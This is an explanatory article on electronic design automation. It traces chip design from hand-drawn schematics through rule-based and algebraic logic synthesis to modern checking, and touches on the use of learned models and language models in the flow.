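# Electronic design automation: from rule-based tools to AI-driven chip design

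## How a chip is designed and what the software decides

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design and check integrated circuits and circuit boards. A large chip holds billions of transistors, the electronic switches that carry out its logic, too many to draw or connect by hand. In *Revolution or Hype?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), who include university researchers and engineers from IBM and the EDA company Synopsys, put the EDA industry at $15 billion and the semiconductor market at about $628 billion in 2024.

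Engineers run the tools in a set order called the design flow. It begins with a written specification and ends with the drawings a factory uses to make the chip, and each step turns one description of the circuit into a more detailed one. According to *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026), each level of description lets engineers work faster and on larger designs, but they see and control less of the physical behaviour underneath.

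The engineer makes some of the decisions in this flow. Algorithms, which are procedures that programmers wrote in advance, make many more, and learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training, now make some too. In supervised learning, a program adjusts itself on examples with known answers, such as layouts and their measured delays, until it can estimate the answer for a new case. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the outcome and learns to choose actions that raise the reward. A language model is a neural network, a very large adjustable mathematical function, trained on text to predict what comes next, and can write hardware code as well as prose. An agent is a language model that plans steps, runs tools and revises its work based on the results.

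### Specification and RTL

A specification states, usually in prose, what a chip must do. For a small circuit it might read: "There are two data inputs, a and b, and a select input, s. When s is 0, the output y equals a. When s is 1, y equals b." Engineers call this circuit a two-input selector, or multiplexer. People decide what the specification says, and for a real chip it also covers speed, power and cost.

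A designer then rewrites the specification at register-transfer level (RTL), as code that describes how data moves between a circuit's registers on each tick of the clock. Registers are small stores that take in a new value at each tick. The selector has none of its own and would normally sit between registers in a larger design. In Verilog, a common language for RTL, it takes three lines:

```verilog
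module selector (input a, input b, input s, output y);
  assign y = s ? b : a;
endmodule
```

The middle line means "if s is 1, y takes the value of b; otherwise, it takes the value of a". Engineers used to write all such code themselves, but language models now write some of it. Igor Markov of Synopsys, who contributed to the paper by Xu and colleagues, says the models' commercial uses already include writing short pieces of RTL and tool scripts.

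Before going further, engineers check the code in simulation. A testbench, itself a piece of code, feeds inputs to the simulated design and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The selector has three one-bit inputs, so a testbench can try all eight possible cases. Trying every case quickly becomes impractical as circuits grow. A multiplier for two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 pairs of inputs, and a simulator that tried a billion pairs a second would need more than 580 years. Engineers therefore choose which cases to simulate, or use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design has a stated property for all inputs.

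The engineer also decides which parts of the design to take ready-made. A reusable piece of circuit design, such as a memory controller, is called an IP block and is often licensed from another company. Some blocks have to come ready-made because synthesis may not be able to derive them from general code. Debian's *example_synth.rst*, a worked example for the synthesis program Yosys, gives the example of a phase-locked loop, a circuit that generates a clock signal, for which the designer may need to name the manufacturer's block directly. The tools take the chosen block as given, so they will connect it and lay it out even if it is unsuitable.

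### Logic synthesis

Logic synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Yosys, an open-source tool, first replaces the `?:` expression with an abstract multiplexer that computes Y = S ? B : A, as YosysHQ's *Multiplexers* explains. This multiplexer has no size or speed yet. Technology mapping then replaces it with cells from the factory's library, a catalogue of gates already drawn and measured. The library for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process includes a suitable cell with inputs A0, A1 and S and an output X, described in SkyWater PDK's *sky130_fd_sc_hd__mux2*. The selector's netlist could then be a single entry, with a, b, s and y connected to those four pins. The tool could instead build the function from simpler gates, as (a AND NOT s) OR (b AND s).

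Libraries usually offer the same function in several versions, and choosing among them is a large part of what synthesis does. *mxn2 standard cell family*, a data sheet for a generic 0.13-micrometre process, lists a selector cell 3.52 micrometres wide and a faster design that is 5.28 micrometres wide. It models delay as a fixed part plus a part that grows with the electrical load the cell has to drive. For a rising output after a change on the select pin, with the load in femtofarads, the delays in picoseconds are

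- narrow cell: 119 + 3.33 × load
- wide cell: 55 + 3.41 × load

At a load of 10 femtofarads, that comes to about 152 picoseconds against 89. The wide cell also leaks more current when idle (1.49 nanowatts against 1.03) but uses slightly less power each time it switches. Engineers summarise such trade-offs as PPA (power, performance and area). Swapping one cell for the other changes all three but is function-preserving, because the logic stays the same.

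The engineer supplies the cell library, sets a target delay and may forbid particular cells, and the algorithm decides the rest. Yosys passes the logic to the program ABC, and the default script in YosysHQ's *Technology mapping* runs a fixed sequence of commands. They convert the logic into a uniform network, merge parts that compute the same thing, restructure what remains and finally pick library cells. A learned system can choose some of the settings instead of the engineer. For example, Synopsys's DSO.ai adjusts a flow's commands and parameters to improve power, performance and area, without using a language model.

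### Floorplanning, place and route

Physical design turns the netlist into geometry. *OpenLayout* (2026) divides the work into five steps. Floorplanning fixes the core area, the pin positions along the edge and the regions for large blocks. Power planning lays out the metal grid that supplies current. Placement gives every cell a legal position. Clock tree synthesis builds the network that carries the clock signal to the registers, and routing assigns the remaining connections to wires on the chip's metal layers.

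The selector enters this stage as a netlist entry with no location. Floorplanning sets the outline it must fit into and puts its four pins on the edge. Placement gives its cell coordinates in a row of other cells, and routing connects the cell to the pins with four signal wires. The selector needs no clock tree synthesis because it contains no register. The stage produces a file, usually in GDSII format, that describes the shapes on each layer.

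In this part of the flow, the engineer mostly sets limits, such as the chip's outline and the clock period, and algorithms choose the positions of the cells and the paths of the wires. The engineer can also place large blocks by hand, and ocdcpro's list of steps for the open-source flow LibreLane includes one for this. *Large Processor Chip Model* (2025) describes two uses of learned systems here: reinforcement learning for placement, and neural networks that predict timing, power and congestion (too many wires competing for the same space) before the slower tools calculate them.

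How much physical design still depends on engineers is disputed. OpenROAD, an open-source project, advertises a flow that goes from RTL to finished layout within 24 hours without human intervention, and reports over 600 tape-outs, or layouts sent to the factory. Those tape-outs used the older 130- and 180-nanometre processes, and a tape-out is weaker evidence than a working chip. Larger designs have needed more manual work. *Insights from Basilisk* (2024) describes the use of open-source tools to design a multi-million-gate processor chip able to run Linux. The designers first reran an earlier flow, which left hundreds of manufacturing-rule violations after routing. They had to adjust the placement program's settings to make dense regions routable, and because each setting applied to the whole chip, loosening one crowded area disturbed the others. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for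 HEP* (2025), which compares tools on chips for high-energy physics, measures this kind of work by counting manual iterations, each a complete rerun of place and route after an engineer has edited the constraints, scripts or floorplan.

### Signoff and tape-out

Signoff is the final set of checks before manufacture. LibreLane's *Newcomers’ Tutorial* runs the main ones on a 32-bit multiplier. Design rule checking compares the layout with the factory's geometric rules, such as the minimum gap between two pieces of metal. Layout-versus-schematic checking uses the shapes in the layout to work out which components are connected, then compares the result with the netlist. If a router had left the selector's s wire short of its pin, this check would report an open connection.

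Static timing analysis adds up the delays along every path between registers. Data must arrive before the clock tick that stores it, but not so early that it overwrites the previous value. The tutorial's multiplier has a clock period of 25 nanoseconds, and the tool analyses it under nine combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature. The tightest margin for late data is 16.2 nanoseconds, with slow transistors at 100 °C and 1.60 volts. For early data it is only 0.11 nanoseconds, with fast transistors at −40 °C and 1.95 volts. Timing analysis confirms that a circuit will perform its function in time, but according to LibreLane it "tells nothing about the correctness of that function".

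At signoff, the factory sets the rules, algorithms apply them, and engineers decide whether the results are good enough to proceed. Learned systems play little part in that decision. Leon Stok of IBM, writing with Xu and colleagues, finds language models useful for picking out the important lines in long timing and power reports, but argues that they cannot provide the complete accuracy across billions of transistors that signoff requires.

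At tape-out, the company sends the finished layout to the factory. After that, errors are expensive because software usually cannot repair a fault in the silicon. The company has to correct the design, pay for new masks (the stencils that carry the pattern) and wait for another production run. Youngman and colleagues estimate that such a respin costs millions of dollars and causes a delay of several months.

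### Producing and checking, preserving and creating

Some of these programs produce a version of the design, and others only check one. LibreLane alternates between the two. After synthesis and before floorplanning, it runs separate steps that look for cells the tool failed to map and for other faults in the netlist. If a good checker follows, a program that produces poor work only wastes time or leaves the chip larger and slower than it could have been, but a faulty checker can let a broken chip through. For this reason, LibreLane runs design rule checking with two programs, each of which catches errors the other misses.

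Checks also catch errors only when someone runs them. LibreLane's *Built-in Flows and their Configuration Variables* shows that design rule checking is on by default, but equivalence checking, which formally proves that two versions of a circuit compute the same function, is off.

A second distinction concerns the work itself. Synthesis, cell sizing, placement and routing are all supposed to preserve a function that already exists. Writing RTL from a specification creates that function. Suppose that the designer of the selector had confused the two inputs and written

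```verilog
assign y = s ? a : b;
```

If a designer swapped a selector's inputs in the RTL, synthesis would produce a working selector with the same swap. The layout would obey every geometric rule and match the netlist, and the design would meet timing. Equivalence checking would also pass, because the netlist computes exactly what the RTL describes. Only a comparison with the specification can expose the mistake. Because the specification is a paragraph of English, someone must first turn it into a testbench or a formal property, and they may misread it the same way the designer did.

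A tool that preserves a circuit's function can use any internal method, however unusual, because the earlier version of the circuit serves as an exact reference. A checker can compare the two versions without knowing how the tool works. When a language model writes RTL from a prose description, there is no such reference to check the result against. How much an engineer can safely delegate depends more on whether this reference exists than on whether the software is old or new.

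### "Rule-based" and "deterministic"

People often call the established tools rule-based to distinguish them from learned ones. The label fits design rule checking, which applies a list of rules, but it describes synthesis and placement poorly. Even 20 different cells in 20 slots allow about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements, so no program can try every placement of a real chip. Placement programs instead search using heuristics, rules of thumb that tend to lead to good answers but don't guarantee the best one. OpenROAD's placer, in its basic mode, aims for short wires and an even spread of cells but doesn't account for local routing patterns, which is how the congestion in the Basilisk chip could arise. Xu and colleagues write that such methods generally settle on local optima, designs that no small change will improve even though a quite different design would be better.

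Most of these tools are nevertheless deterministic, meaning that the same input and settings always give the same output. LibreLane's stated aim is "same tools, same flow, same configuration; same result". But the tools are often unpredictable, because a small change to the input can change the output so much that a user can't foresee even roughly what an edit will do. For example, slightly enlarging a cell can push its neighbours aside, lengthen their wires and change the path the search takes, which can affect timing and power far from the edit. Engineers call the resulting variation tool noise.

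Learned systems also differ in whether they are deterministic. A trained network that estimates delay can return the same number for the same layout every time. Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same request can produce different code each time, some of it wrong. Rolf Drechsler of the University of Bremen, another contributor to the paper by Xu and colleagues, would accept this in a tool that produces designs, as long as a deterministic formal check follows.

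## From hand drawing to automatic logic synthesis, 1970s to 1990s

In the 1970s, Intel's engineers designed circuits mostly with pencil and paper. They drew schematics, which show transistors and the connections between them, and layout designers turned these drawings into the shapes on each layer of the chip. Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues recall in *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* that the main design software only stored and checked those shapes. Engineers could also simulate circuits of up to a few hundred transistors, but the 8086 processor of 1978 had 29,000.

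The designers of the 80286, released in 1982 with 134,000 transistors, first wrote an RTL model. They then translated it by hand into gates and transistors, entered the schematics into a computer, and compared the two versions in simulation, signal by signal and cycle by cycle. They had to make every later change in both versions. IBM's mainframe designers complained of the same double work, since they specified a machine in flowcharts and then worked out the gates separately.

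John Darringer, an IBM researcher, wondered whether a program could generate the gates from the flowcharts. Managers told him that people had tried this and failed, as he recounts in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Darringer* (2010). The program he wrote for his doctorate in the late 1960s had produced circuits with at least twice as many gates as they needed. *A New Look at Logic Synthesis* (Darringer and Joyner, 1980) reviewed earlier attempts and found no record of a commercial success.

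### Rules that rewrite gates

Darringer's project grew into IBM's Logic Synthesis System (LSS), which was rule-based. Each rule consisted of a small pattern of gates, a replacement that computed the same function, and a condition for making the swap. Darringer and Joyner describe three rounds of simplification in *Logic Synthesizer*, their patent on the method. The program first translates the flowchart literally into AND and OR gates and simplifies them. It then converts the result to NAND or NOR gates and simplifies again. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when all its inputs are 1, and NAND gates alone can build any logic function. Finally, the program converts the design to the cells of the target chip and simplifies it once more.

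A rule labelled NTR2 shortens a chain of three gates to one. Suppose that x and y enter a NAND gate, whose output passes through an inverter and then enters a second NAND gate together with z:

```
NAND( NOT( NAND(x, y) ), z )   →   NAND(x, y, z)
```

The first NAND gate and the inverter together compute x AND y, so the last gate can take x and y directly. Its output is still 0 only when all three inputs are 1, and the swap reduces the number of connections from five to three. But if the inverter feeds four gates, each with one other input, the program has to connect x and y to all four, which increases the number of connections from eleven to twelve. The rule's condition therefore blocks the swap whenever it would add connections.

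The rules also affect one another. NTR1 removes two inverters in a row and always applies. NTR5 and NTR6 save cells but lengthen paths, and they can create new pairs of inverters, so LSS runs NTR1 again after them. Darringer and Joyner found workable sequences of rules, which they called scenarios, through extensive experiments. One scenario favoured small circuits and another fast ones. For example, in a technology where a four-input gate takes one cell and an eight-input gate takes two, the small scenario could replace two large gates with three small ones, which saved one cell but added a gate to the signal's path.

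On one of the first three chips, LSS beat the manual design by only one circuit. The sceptical designer went through all 20 or 25 pages of logic diagrams, complaining that the machine-generated names and the arrangement made them unreadable, before he agreed that the result was right. IBM then had a module of 100 chips to design and too few people, so the manager decided to try synthesis. Darringer told the Computer History Museum that LSS eventually produced 96 of the 100 completely automatically. The program needed constant repair, and the researchers were on site every week while designers demanded to know why it was generating "junk". IBM also had a program that could prove that the gates matched the flowchart, so designers didn't have to rely on reading diagrams alone to accept a result.

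General Electric's SOCRATES began independently in the early 1980s. Aart de Geus and a colleague had designed an array of multiplexers that could be more efficient than ordinary gates, but GE's designers had learned to think in NAND and NOR gates and found it hard to use. De Geus's group therefore wrote a program to generate the circuits. The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Aart de Geus* (2009) describes how designers in the next row of cubicles supplied the rules. When a designer looked at the program's output and suggested a faster arrangement of gates, the group added that replacement as a rule.

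SOCRATES was an expert system, a program that stores specialists' knowledge as if-then rules and chooses which to apply. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used the same approach for other design steps. The Design Automation Assistant (DAA), by Thaddeus Kowalski and Donald Thomas, turned a description of an algorithm into registers, arithmetic units and the connections between them, using rules drawn partly from interviews with designers. TALIB, by Jin Kim and John McDermott, laid out small groups of transistors. The rules in DAA and TALIB chose parts and positions for a new design, whereas an LSS rule replaces part of an existing circuit with an equivalent one.

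Adding a rule to these systems could be easy. *A Rule-Based System for Optimizing Combinational Logic* (de Geus and Cohen, 1985) describes a module that encoded new rules automatically, so users could extend SOCRATES themselves. Making a growing collection of rules work well together was harder. A new rule could undo the work of an older one or create patterns that called for a different order, as the LSS scenarios show. Rules written for one cell library could also be useless for the next, an objection that Robert Brayton, who worked on a separate synthesis project at IBM, raises in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Robert K. “Bob” Brayton* (2014). He calls the LSS approach "peep-hole optimization" because it looked at one small area of gates at a time. An LSS rule usually covered five gates or fewer, so it could miss simplifications across a wider region.

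### Simplifying the equations

Brayton's group worked with several unusual kinds of circuit and had no single cell library to write rules for. They decided to simplify the logic as equations first and choose the cells afterwards. In these equations every variable is 0 or 1, ab means a AND b, + means OR, and a' means NOT a. Take the expression

ab + a'c + bc

The last term is unnecessary. Since either a or a' must be 1, multiplying bc by (a + a') leaves it unchanged:

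bc = bc(a + a') = abc + a'bc

Substituting this into the original expression gives

ab + a'c + bc
= ab + abc + a'c + a'bc
= ab(1 + c) + a'c(1 + b)
= ab + a'c

The final step works because 1 OR anything is 1. This removes an AND gate and one input of the OR gate from the circuit, leaving the two-input selector, in which a selects b or c.

The two circuits always settle on the same output, but they can differ for an instant. When b and c are both 1 and a changes from 1 to 0, ab may switch off before a'c switches on, so the simplified circuit's output can briefly drop to 0. The bc term would have held it at 1. This normally does no harm in a synchronous design, where registers store a value only after the signals have settled. Intel and IBM had adopted strict clocking rules by this time, which let engineers check function and timing separately.

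A person can find the unnecessary term in an expression this short. For longer ones, an exact procedure known as Quine-McCluskey dates from the early decades of the field, but the work it has to do can grow explosively with the number of variables. Brayton and three colleagues published a faster heuristic method, ESPRESSO, as a book in 1984. As Villa (2019), in *Quo vadis, Logic Synthesis*, outlines, it repeats three operations:

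- Expand removes variables from a term for as long as the term doesn't turn on the output where it should be 0. A shorter term covers more input combinations and may make other terms unnecessary.
- Irredundant deletes terms whose input combinations the others already cover. This is the operation that removes bc in the example.
- Reduce adds variables back to the remaining terms without leaving any required combination uncovered, so that the next expansion can go in a different direction.

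ESPRESSO minimises two-level logic, in which a layer of AND gates feeds a layer of OR gates. This suits a programmable logic array (PLA), a regular grid of transistors with that structure, but suits other circuits badly. Darringer recalled paths in IBM's chips that were 20 or 30 gates deep, and said that the number of terms would "explode" if a program flattened them to two levels. For example, a circuit that outputs 1 when an odd number of its 20 inputs are 1 can be built from a chain of 19 two-input exclusive-OR gates, but the two-level version needs 524,288 AND terms. In *Automated logic synthesis*, Darringer reported that the run time of IBM's local rules grew almost in proportion to the size of the circuit.

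MIS, which Brayton and colleagues published in 1987 at the University of California, Berkeley, applied algebra to logic of any depth. One of its operations is factoring:

ac + ad + bc + bd = (a + b)(c + d)

The left side needs four AND gates and a four-input OR gate, and the right side needs two OR gates and one AND gate. Another operation, extraction, finds an expression such as (a + b) that occurs in several places and builds it once for all of them. Collapsing does the reverse, merging a shared expression back into the expressions that use it so that the program can try another division. None of these operations depends on a particular cell library.

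Engineers still had to decide the order in which to apply the operations. Villa notes that they ran those of MIS in heuristic scripts, fixed sequences that balanced the quality of the result against computing time. Algebraic methods did not entirely replace rules, either. Gregory, De Geus and colleagues (1986) explain in *SOCRATES* that by 1986 the system used Boolean and algebraic methods to simplify the logic, but kept its expert system for improving the circuit in the chosen cells.

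### Placing cells by simulated annealing

TimberWolf, also from Berkeley, used chance to decide where cells should go. It starts with some arrangement of cells and repeatedly proposes a random change, such as swapping two of them. It then calculates the effect on a cost, such as the total length of wire. If the cost falls, the program accepts the change. If the cost rises by Δ, it accepts the change with probability

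exp(−Δ/T)

T, called the temperature, starts high and falls during the run. If a swap would lengthen the wires by 10 units, the probability of accepting it is exp(−0.5), or about 61 per cent, at T = 20, and exp(−5), or about 0.7 per cent, at T = 2. Early in the run, the program often accepts swaps that make the layout worse, which lets it leave an arrangement that no single swap could improve. Later it rejects nearly all such swaps. The method is named after annealing, in which slow cooling lets the atoms of a metal settle into a more orderly structure.

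Gelsinger and colleagues write that the idea "seemed rather chaotic at best" but gave good results, and that engineers with enough computer time could keep adjusting its parameters to find better layouts. A rule in SOCRATES recorded a designer's reason for preferring one arrangement to another, but there was no comparable reason for where TimberWolf put a particular cell. Engineers therefore had to judge the whole layout by measuring its size, wiring and speed.

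### Seventy gates at General Electric

GE's engineers tested their synthesis program on an existing design of about 70 gates. They entered the design's logic equations into the computer, which produced a netlist automatically. They had hoped only for the netlist, because designers at the time had to enter schematics by hand to get one. But the new circuit was also 30 per cent smaller and 30 per cent faster than the manual version. Electronic Design's *Technology X*, a team member's account, describes months of further tests with similar success.

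The designers didn't believe the results because they couldn't work out what the computer had done, or even tell whether the netlist was still their circuit. They accepted the results only after the team wrote another program that redrew the netlist as a schematic. The schematic held the same information about the circuit, but it let the designers check the circuit in the way they trusted, by following the signals through the gates themselves. That is practical with 70 gates, but for much larger circuits engineers would come to rely on equivalence checking.

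These figures come from one small circuit, and the people who reported them had built the program. The computer maker Sun later obtained the same result, though de Geus is again the source. He told the Computer History Museum that in late 1987 or early 1988 Sun supplied a finished circuit as a test, and within minutes the program made it 30 per cent smaller and 30 per cent faster. Sun at first thought this had to be wrong, but its engineers checked the circuit for two or three weeks and reported that it worked. In its summary of the SOCRATES research, Semiconductor Engineering is more restrained, saying the program's circuits "compared well" with the work of expert designers.

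### Intel's 386 and 486

Intel began work on the 386 processor in 1982. The chip would have 275,000 transistors, about twice as many as the 286, and the company wanted a new processor every two years. Gelsinger and Albert Yu, who managed the microprocessor division, visited Berkeley to see what its researchers could offer. Intel agreed to fund their work and to try automatic synthesis and layout on the 386's control logic, the circuits that direct the rest of the processor.

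The switch from NMOS to CMOS helped Intel automate logic design on the 386. An NMOS gate works only if its transistors have the right relative sizes, and designers of Intel's earlier NMOS chips had many tricks that a standard gate symbol couldn't represent. CMOS is less sensitive to those sizes, so the 386 engineers could build circuits from a library of standard cells. They used ESPRESSO to simplify the logic, TimberWolf to place the cells, and then an in-house program for detailed placement and routing. The results were good enough for the team to replace all the small PLAs inherited from the 286 with automatically generated blocks. Engineers did not use synthesis for the input and output circuits, the data and address path, the microcode or three large PLAs, and they continued to optimise circuits such as the data path by hand.

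The 486 had 1.2 million transistors and reused much less of the earlier design. Its team set out to eliminate manual schematics from the control logic and go straight from RTL to layout. For the logic software, the team planned to use MIS, which was still an experimental workbench for graduate students. Gene Hill, who directed microprocessor development, considered running a more conservative plan in parallel. He asked Gary Gannot, Intel's representative at Berkeley, whether code written by students would be reliable enough for production. Gannot said he felt very comfortable with it, and Hill gave up 15 open positions in his own budget so the tools group could hire engineers.

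Intel called the resulting system RLS, for RTL to Layout Synthesis. Its engineers wrote RTL in a new in-house language, iHDL, because the general programming languages they had used before didn't describe hardware precisely enough. RLS separated the registers from the logic between them, and MIS reduced each block of logic to a network of generic NAND gates. Another step, which Berkeley developed at Intel's request, chose real cells from the library. RLS then put the registers back and passed the netlist to the layout programs. Agreeing on the library was one of the most difficult parts, because every project group wanted its own cells.

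Gelsinger and colleagues call RLS the first RTL-to-layout system used in a major microprocessor programme. This is an insider's judgement, since Gelsinger led its methodology and then managed the 486 design, and the group acknowledges similar synthesis projects at other companies in the 1980s. RLS covered only the control logic. Engineers still laid out the regular data path by hand because this made it denser and faster. This division of labour continued on the 1993 Pentium, where translating the data path by hand became the main bottleneck.

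### Design Compiler

Intel and IBM could afford to develop their own synthesis systems, but most chip companies had to wait for a commercial one. When GE left the semiconductor business in the mid-1980s, de Geus and six former members of his group took their technology to a new company, which became Synopsys. They redesigned SOCRATES and combined it with static timing analysis, so that the program could find the slowest path and rework the logic along it. De Geus considers this the main advantage over academic tools, which mostly aimed to reduce the amount of logic. Synopsys announced the redesigned program, Design Compiler, in 1988.

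Jan Decaluwe evaluated the program at the telecommunications company Alcatel in early 1990, in his first assignment as a hardware designer. In *Synthesis was my first love*, Decaluwe (2009) recalls giving it one Verilog example after another, expecting it to fail each time, and always getting a correct and efficient circuit. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *HDLs and logic synthesis tool released*, however, reports that engineers needed skill to write RTL and constraints that the first synthesis tools could use, and that the netlists tended to be larger and slower than manual designs. The 30 per cent gains at GE and Sun don't necessarily contradict this, because in those tests the program started from the logic of a finished circuit. A tool that starts from RTL must also work out a good structure for the circuit.

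According to the museum, synthesis became common around 1990, once static timing analysis and equivalence checking had become established. De Geus recalls that designers gave up tricks such as choosing the size of individual transistors inside a gate, because the time synthesis saved was worth more to them.

With synthesis, engineers no longer drew the gates or read through them page by page. They still wrote and simulated the RTL, set the timing targets and studied the paths that missed them. *Technology X*, written 17 years after the GE team began work on timing optimisation, reports a synthesised design of almost 7 million gates, which would have filled more than 230,000 pages of schematics at 30 gates to a page.

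## Checking what the software produced, 1990s and 2000s

Engineers relied on separate programs to check designs, because nobody could check 230,000 pages of schematics by reading them. These programs compared each version of a design with the previous one, added up its signal delays and measured the shapes in its layout.

### Equivalence checking

When a synthesis tool shortens a circuit F = ab + a'c + bc to G = ab + a'c, an equivalence checker has to confirm that both compute the same function. The checker connects F and G to the same inputs and feeds their outputs into an exclusive-OR gate, whose output D is 1 only when F and G differ. Engineers call this combined circuit a miter. F and G are equivalent if D can never be 1. Trying every combination of inputs is impractical for larger circuits, so the checker needs another way to prove that D is always 0.

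One method uses binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram is a flowchart that tests the inputs in a fixed order and ends at 0 or 1. The program merges identical branches and removes tests that make no difference. For a given order, each function then has exactly one diagram. If the diagrams for F and G test a first, they continue like this:

| | a = 1 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| F | b + bc = b | c + bc = c |
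| G | b | c |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Both diagrams test a, then b if a is 1 or c if a is 0. They are identical, and the diagram for D shrinks to a constant 0.

A satisfiability solver instead searches for inputs that make D equal 1. It assigns values, works out which other values in the circuit must follow, and backs up when it meets a contradiction. F contains every term of G, so the two can differ only if F is 1 and G is 0. G is 0 only if ab and a'c are both 0, so F can then be 1 only if bc is 1, which means b = 1 and c = 1. But with b = 1, ab is 0 only if a = 0, and with c = 1, a'c is 0 only if a = 1. No input satisfies both, so the circuits are equivalent. If the synthesis tool had wrongly deleted a'c instead of bc, the solver would have found a = 0, b = 0, c = 1, and an engineer could have simulated that case to see the fault.

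Both methods can take exponentially long on difficult circuits. Checkers keep the problem small by pairing each register in one version with a register in the other and comparing only the logic between them. Circuits whose registers don't correspond need a harder, sequential form of the check, and Intel wrote separate tools for the two cases.

Intel used formal comparison on the hand-designed data path of the Pentium. Simulating the schematics against the RTL, as Intel had done on the 286, took a great deal of computer time and still let bugs through. Gadi Singer's method extracted logic expressions from the transistors and compared them mathematically with the RTL. Gelsinger and colleagues, including Singer, report that engineers no longer had to write tests for this comparison. Other companies changed more slowly. In *Tutorial*, a 1996 guide to synthesis systems from Synopsys, Rudell reports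 that engineers often still simulated the netlist after synthesis. Some design teams allowed synthesis to make only changes that a separate program could verify.

A successful check guarantees that the two versions compute the same values for every input if their registers start with the same contents. The library must also describe correctly what each cell does, and any inputs the engineer has ruled out must never occur.

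### Static timing analysis

Equivalence checking covers only the values a circuit settles on and ignores how long it takes to settle. Intel's engineers used to discover that delay mostly by testing finished chips. On the 286, they slowed the clock until the chip worked, then sped it up while lengthening individual ticks, such as the 49th, to find which operation needed more time. Other manufacturers licensed to make the 286 soon found ways to make it faster, and the competition pushed Intel to adopt static timing analysis.

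The shortened circuit G has a path of three gates, from a through an inverter, an AND gate and the final OR gate. Suppose that every input leaves its register 80 picoseconds after the clock tick, and that the gates take 20, 50 and 60 picoseconds. The analysis adds these up:

- a' is ready at 80 + 20 = 100
- a'c is ready at 100 + 50 = 150
- the output is ready at 150 + 60 = 210

The other term, ab, reaches the OR gate at 130, but the program keeps the later time because the output isn't final until both terms arrive. If the clock period is 250 picoseconds and the receiving register must receive its data 30 picoseconds before the next tick, the required time is 220.

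slack = required time − arrival time = 220 − 210 = 10 picoseconds

If a detour in the wiring added 15 picoseconds, the slack would be −5 and the path would fail. The engineer could then speed up the path or slow down the clock. A separate calculation uses the shortest paths to find data that arrives too early. Slowing the clock doesn't fix early data, because the same clock tick that sends the new value also captures the old one.

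The analysis covers every path without test inputs. Some of those paths can never carry a signal, so engineers tell the program to ignore them, and a mistake in that list can hide a real failure. The result also depends on the delay models. Rudell wrote that engineers broadly trusted timing analysis with wire delays taken from the layout, but disagreed about the model itself. Intel had to replace its simplified model of long wires for the Pentium. In a comparison in Kahng's lecture slides, *AI and ML with OpenROAD* (2025), the slack values from two timing tools differed by 123 picoseconds on the same paths. A difference that large would make the 10 picoseconds in the example meaningless.

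### Checking the layout

A design-rule checker treats the layout as a set of polygons on named layers. It can check for a minimum gap of 140 nanometres between wires by widening each wire by 70 nanometres on every side and looking for overlaps. Other rules set the minimum width of a wire, or how far metal must extend past a connection to the layer below. A clean result means that the layout obeys every rule in the factory's file. A faulty layout can still pass if a rule in that file is missing or wrong, and the checker does not test whether the right wires are connected.

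Layout-versus-schematic comparison checks the connections by reconstructing the circuit from the shapes in the layout. Wherever a strip of polysilicon crosses doped silicon, it forms a transistor, so the program records one. The program then traces touching pieces of metal to see which terminals share a wire, and compares the resulting list of components and connections with the netlist. The names in the two lists may differ, so it first matches labelled pins and distinctive components, then follows the connections outward until it has matched everything or found parts that have no match.

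A match guarantees that the layout contains the same components as the netlist, connected in the same way. The guarantee depends on the rules for recognising components. If the engineer tells the program to treat a purchased IP block as a sealed box, the program checks only the connections to the block's pins. Reconstructing a whole chip also takes a long time. For the 486, Intel used a floorplanning program that made blocks fit together at their edges and checked the connections there. Gelsinger and colleagues say this was orders of magnitude faster than reconstructing the layout.

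### Signoff as a contract

When one company designs a chip and another makes it, they must agree on who pays for a bad batch. Kahng calls signoff a "defined business interface" that settles this. At signoff, the designer runs the final checks with tools the factory has approved, and the factory makes the shapes in the layout.

Roughly speaking, if the layout passed every agreed check and the chips come back with wires shorted together, the designer has evidence that the factory is at fault. But if the factory reproduces the layout correctly and the chip adds two numbers wrongly, the designer has to pay for the respin. The factory never agreed to a specification of what the chip should compute, so it has no reason to guarantee the chip's function.

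### Simulation, coverage and assertions

The designer therefore has to check separately that the RTL meets the specification. For large processors, engineers did this mainly by simulation, which tests only a sample of the possible inputs. Bentley's *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* describes several thousand computers running simulations around the clock. A model of the whole chip ran at only 3 to 5 clock cycles a second on a Pentium III machine. By tape-out in December 1999, the team had simulated about 238 billion cycles, which a real 1 GHz processor would run in about four minutes.

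Since engineers could simulate so little, they measured coverage, which is how much of the design their tests had reached. The Pentium 4 team listed almost 2.5 million conditions within individual units and more than 250,000 involving several units. Their tests reached nearly 90 per cent of the first group and 75 per cent of the second. Coverage data also showed that a suite of over 12,000 tests exercised less than 10 per cent of the paths through the processor's microcode, the small built-in programs that carry out complex instructions. The test writers had avoided slow operations such as page faults to save simulation time. After adding these operations to the tests, they found several bugs.

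A condition counts as covered once it has occurred in simulation, but the chip may have responded wrongly without the testbench detecting the error. Coverage also leaves out conditions that nobody thought to list. In *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues write that engineers usually list every interesting scenario they can think of and aim random inputs at those, hoping to hit the others along the way.

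Engineers, and now sometimes language models, also write assertions, which are precise statements that should always hold. A simulator reports an assertion that fails during a run, while a formal tool tries to prove that it can never fail. For the two-input selector, a formal tool could prove that the output equals a or b for all eight input combinations. But the faulty version with swapped inputs would also pass, because its output always equals a or b too. To catch the swap, someone has to read the specification and add an assertion that y equals a when s is 0.

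People also kept reading the RTL. Bentley reports 7,855 logic bugs found before tape-out. Simulation and other dynamic tests found 5,809 of them, code inspection found 1,554, and formal verification, equivalence checking and a few other methods found the remaining 492.

### The Pentium division bug

The Pentium divided numbers with a method called SRT, which produced two binary digits of the answer at each step. The 486 had produced one. Ordinary long division needs exactly the right digit each time. SRT uses the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so there is often a choice of two acceptable digits, and the processor can look one up in a table using only the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor. If p is the remainder, d the divisor and q the chosen digit, the next remainder is

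4(p − qd)

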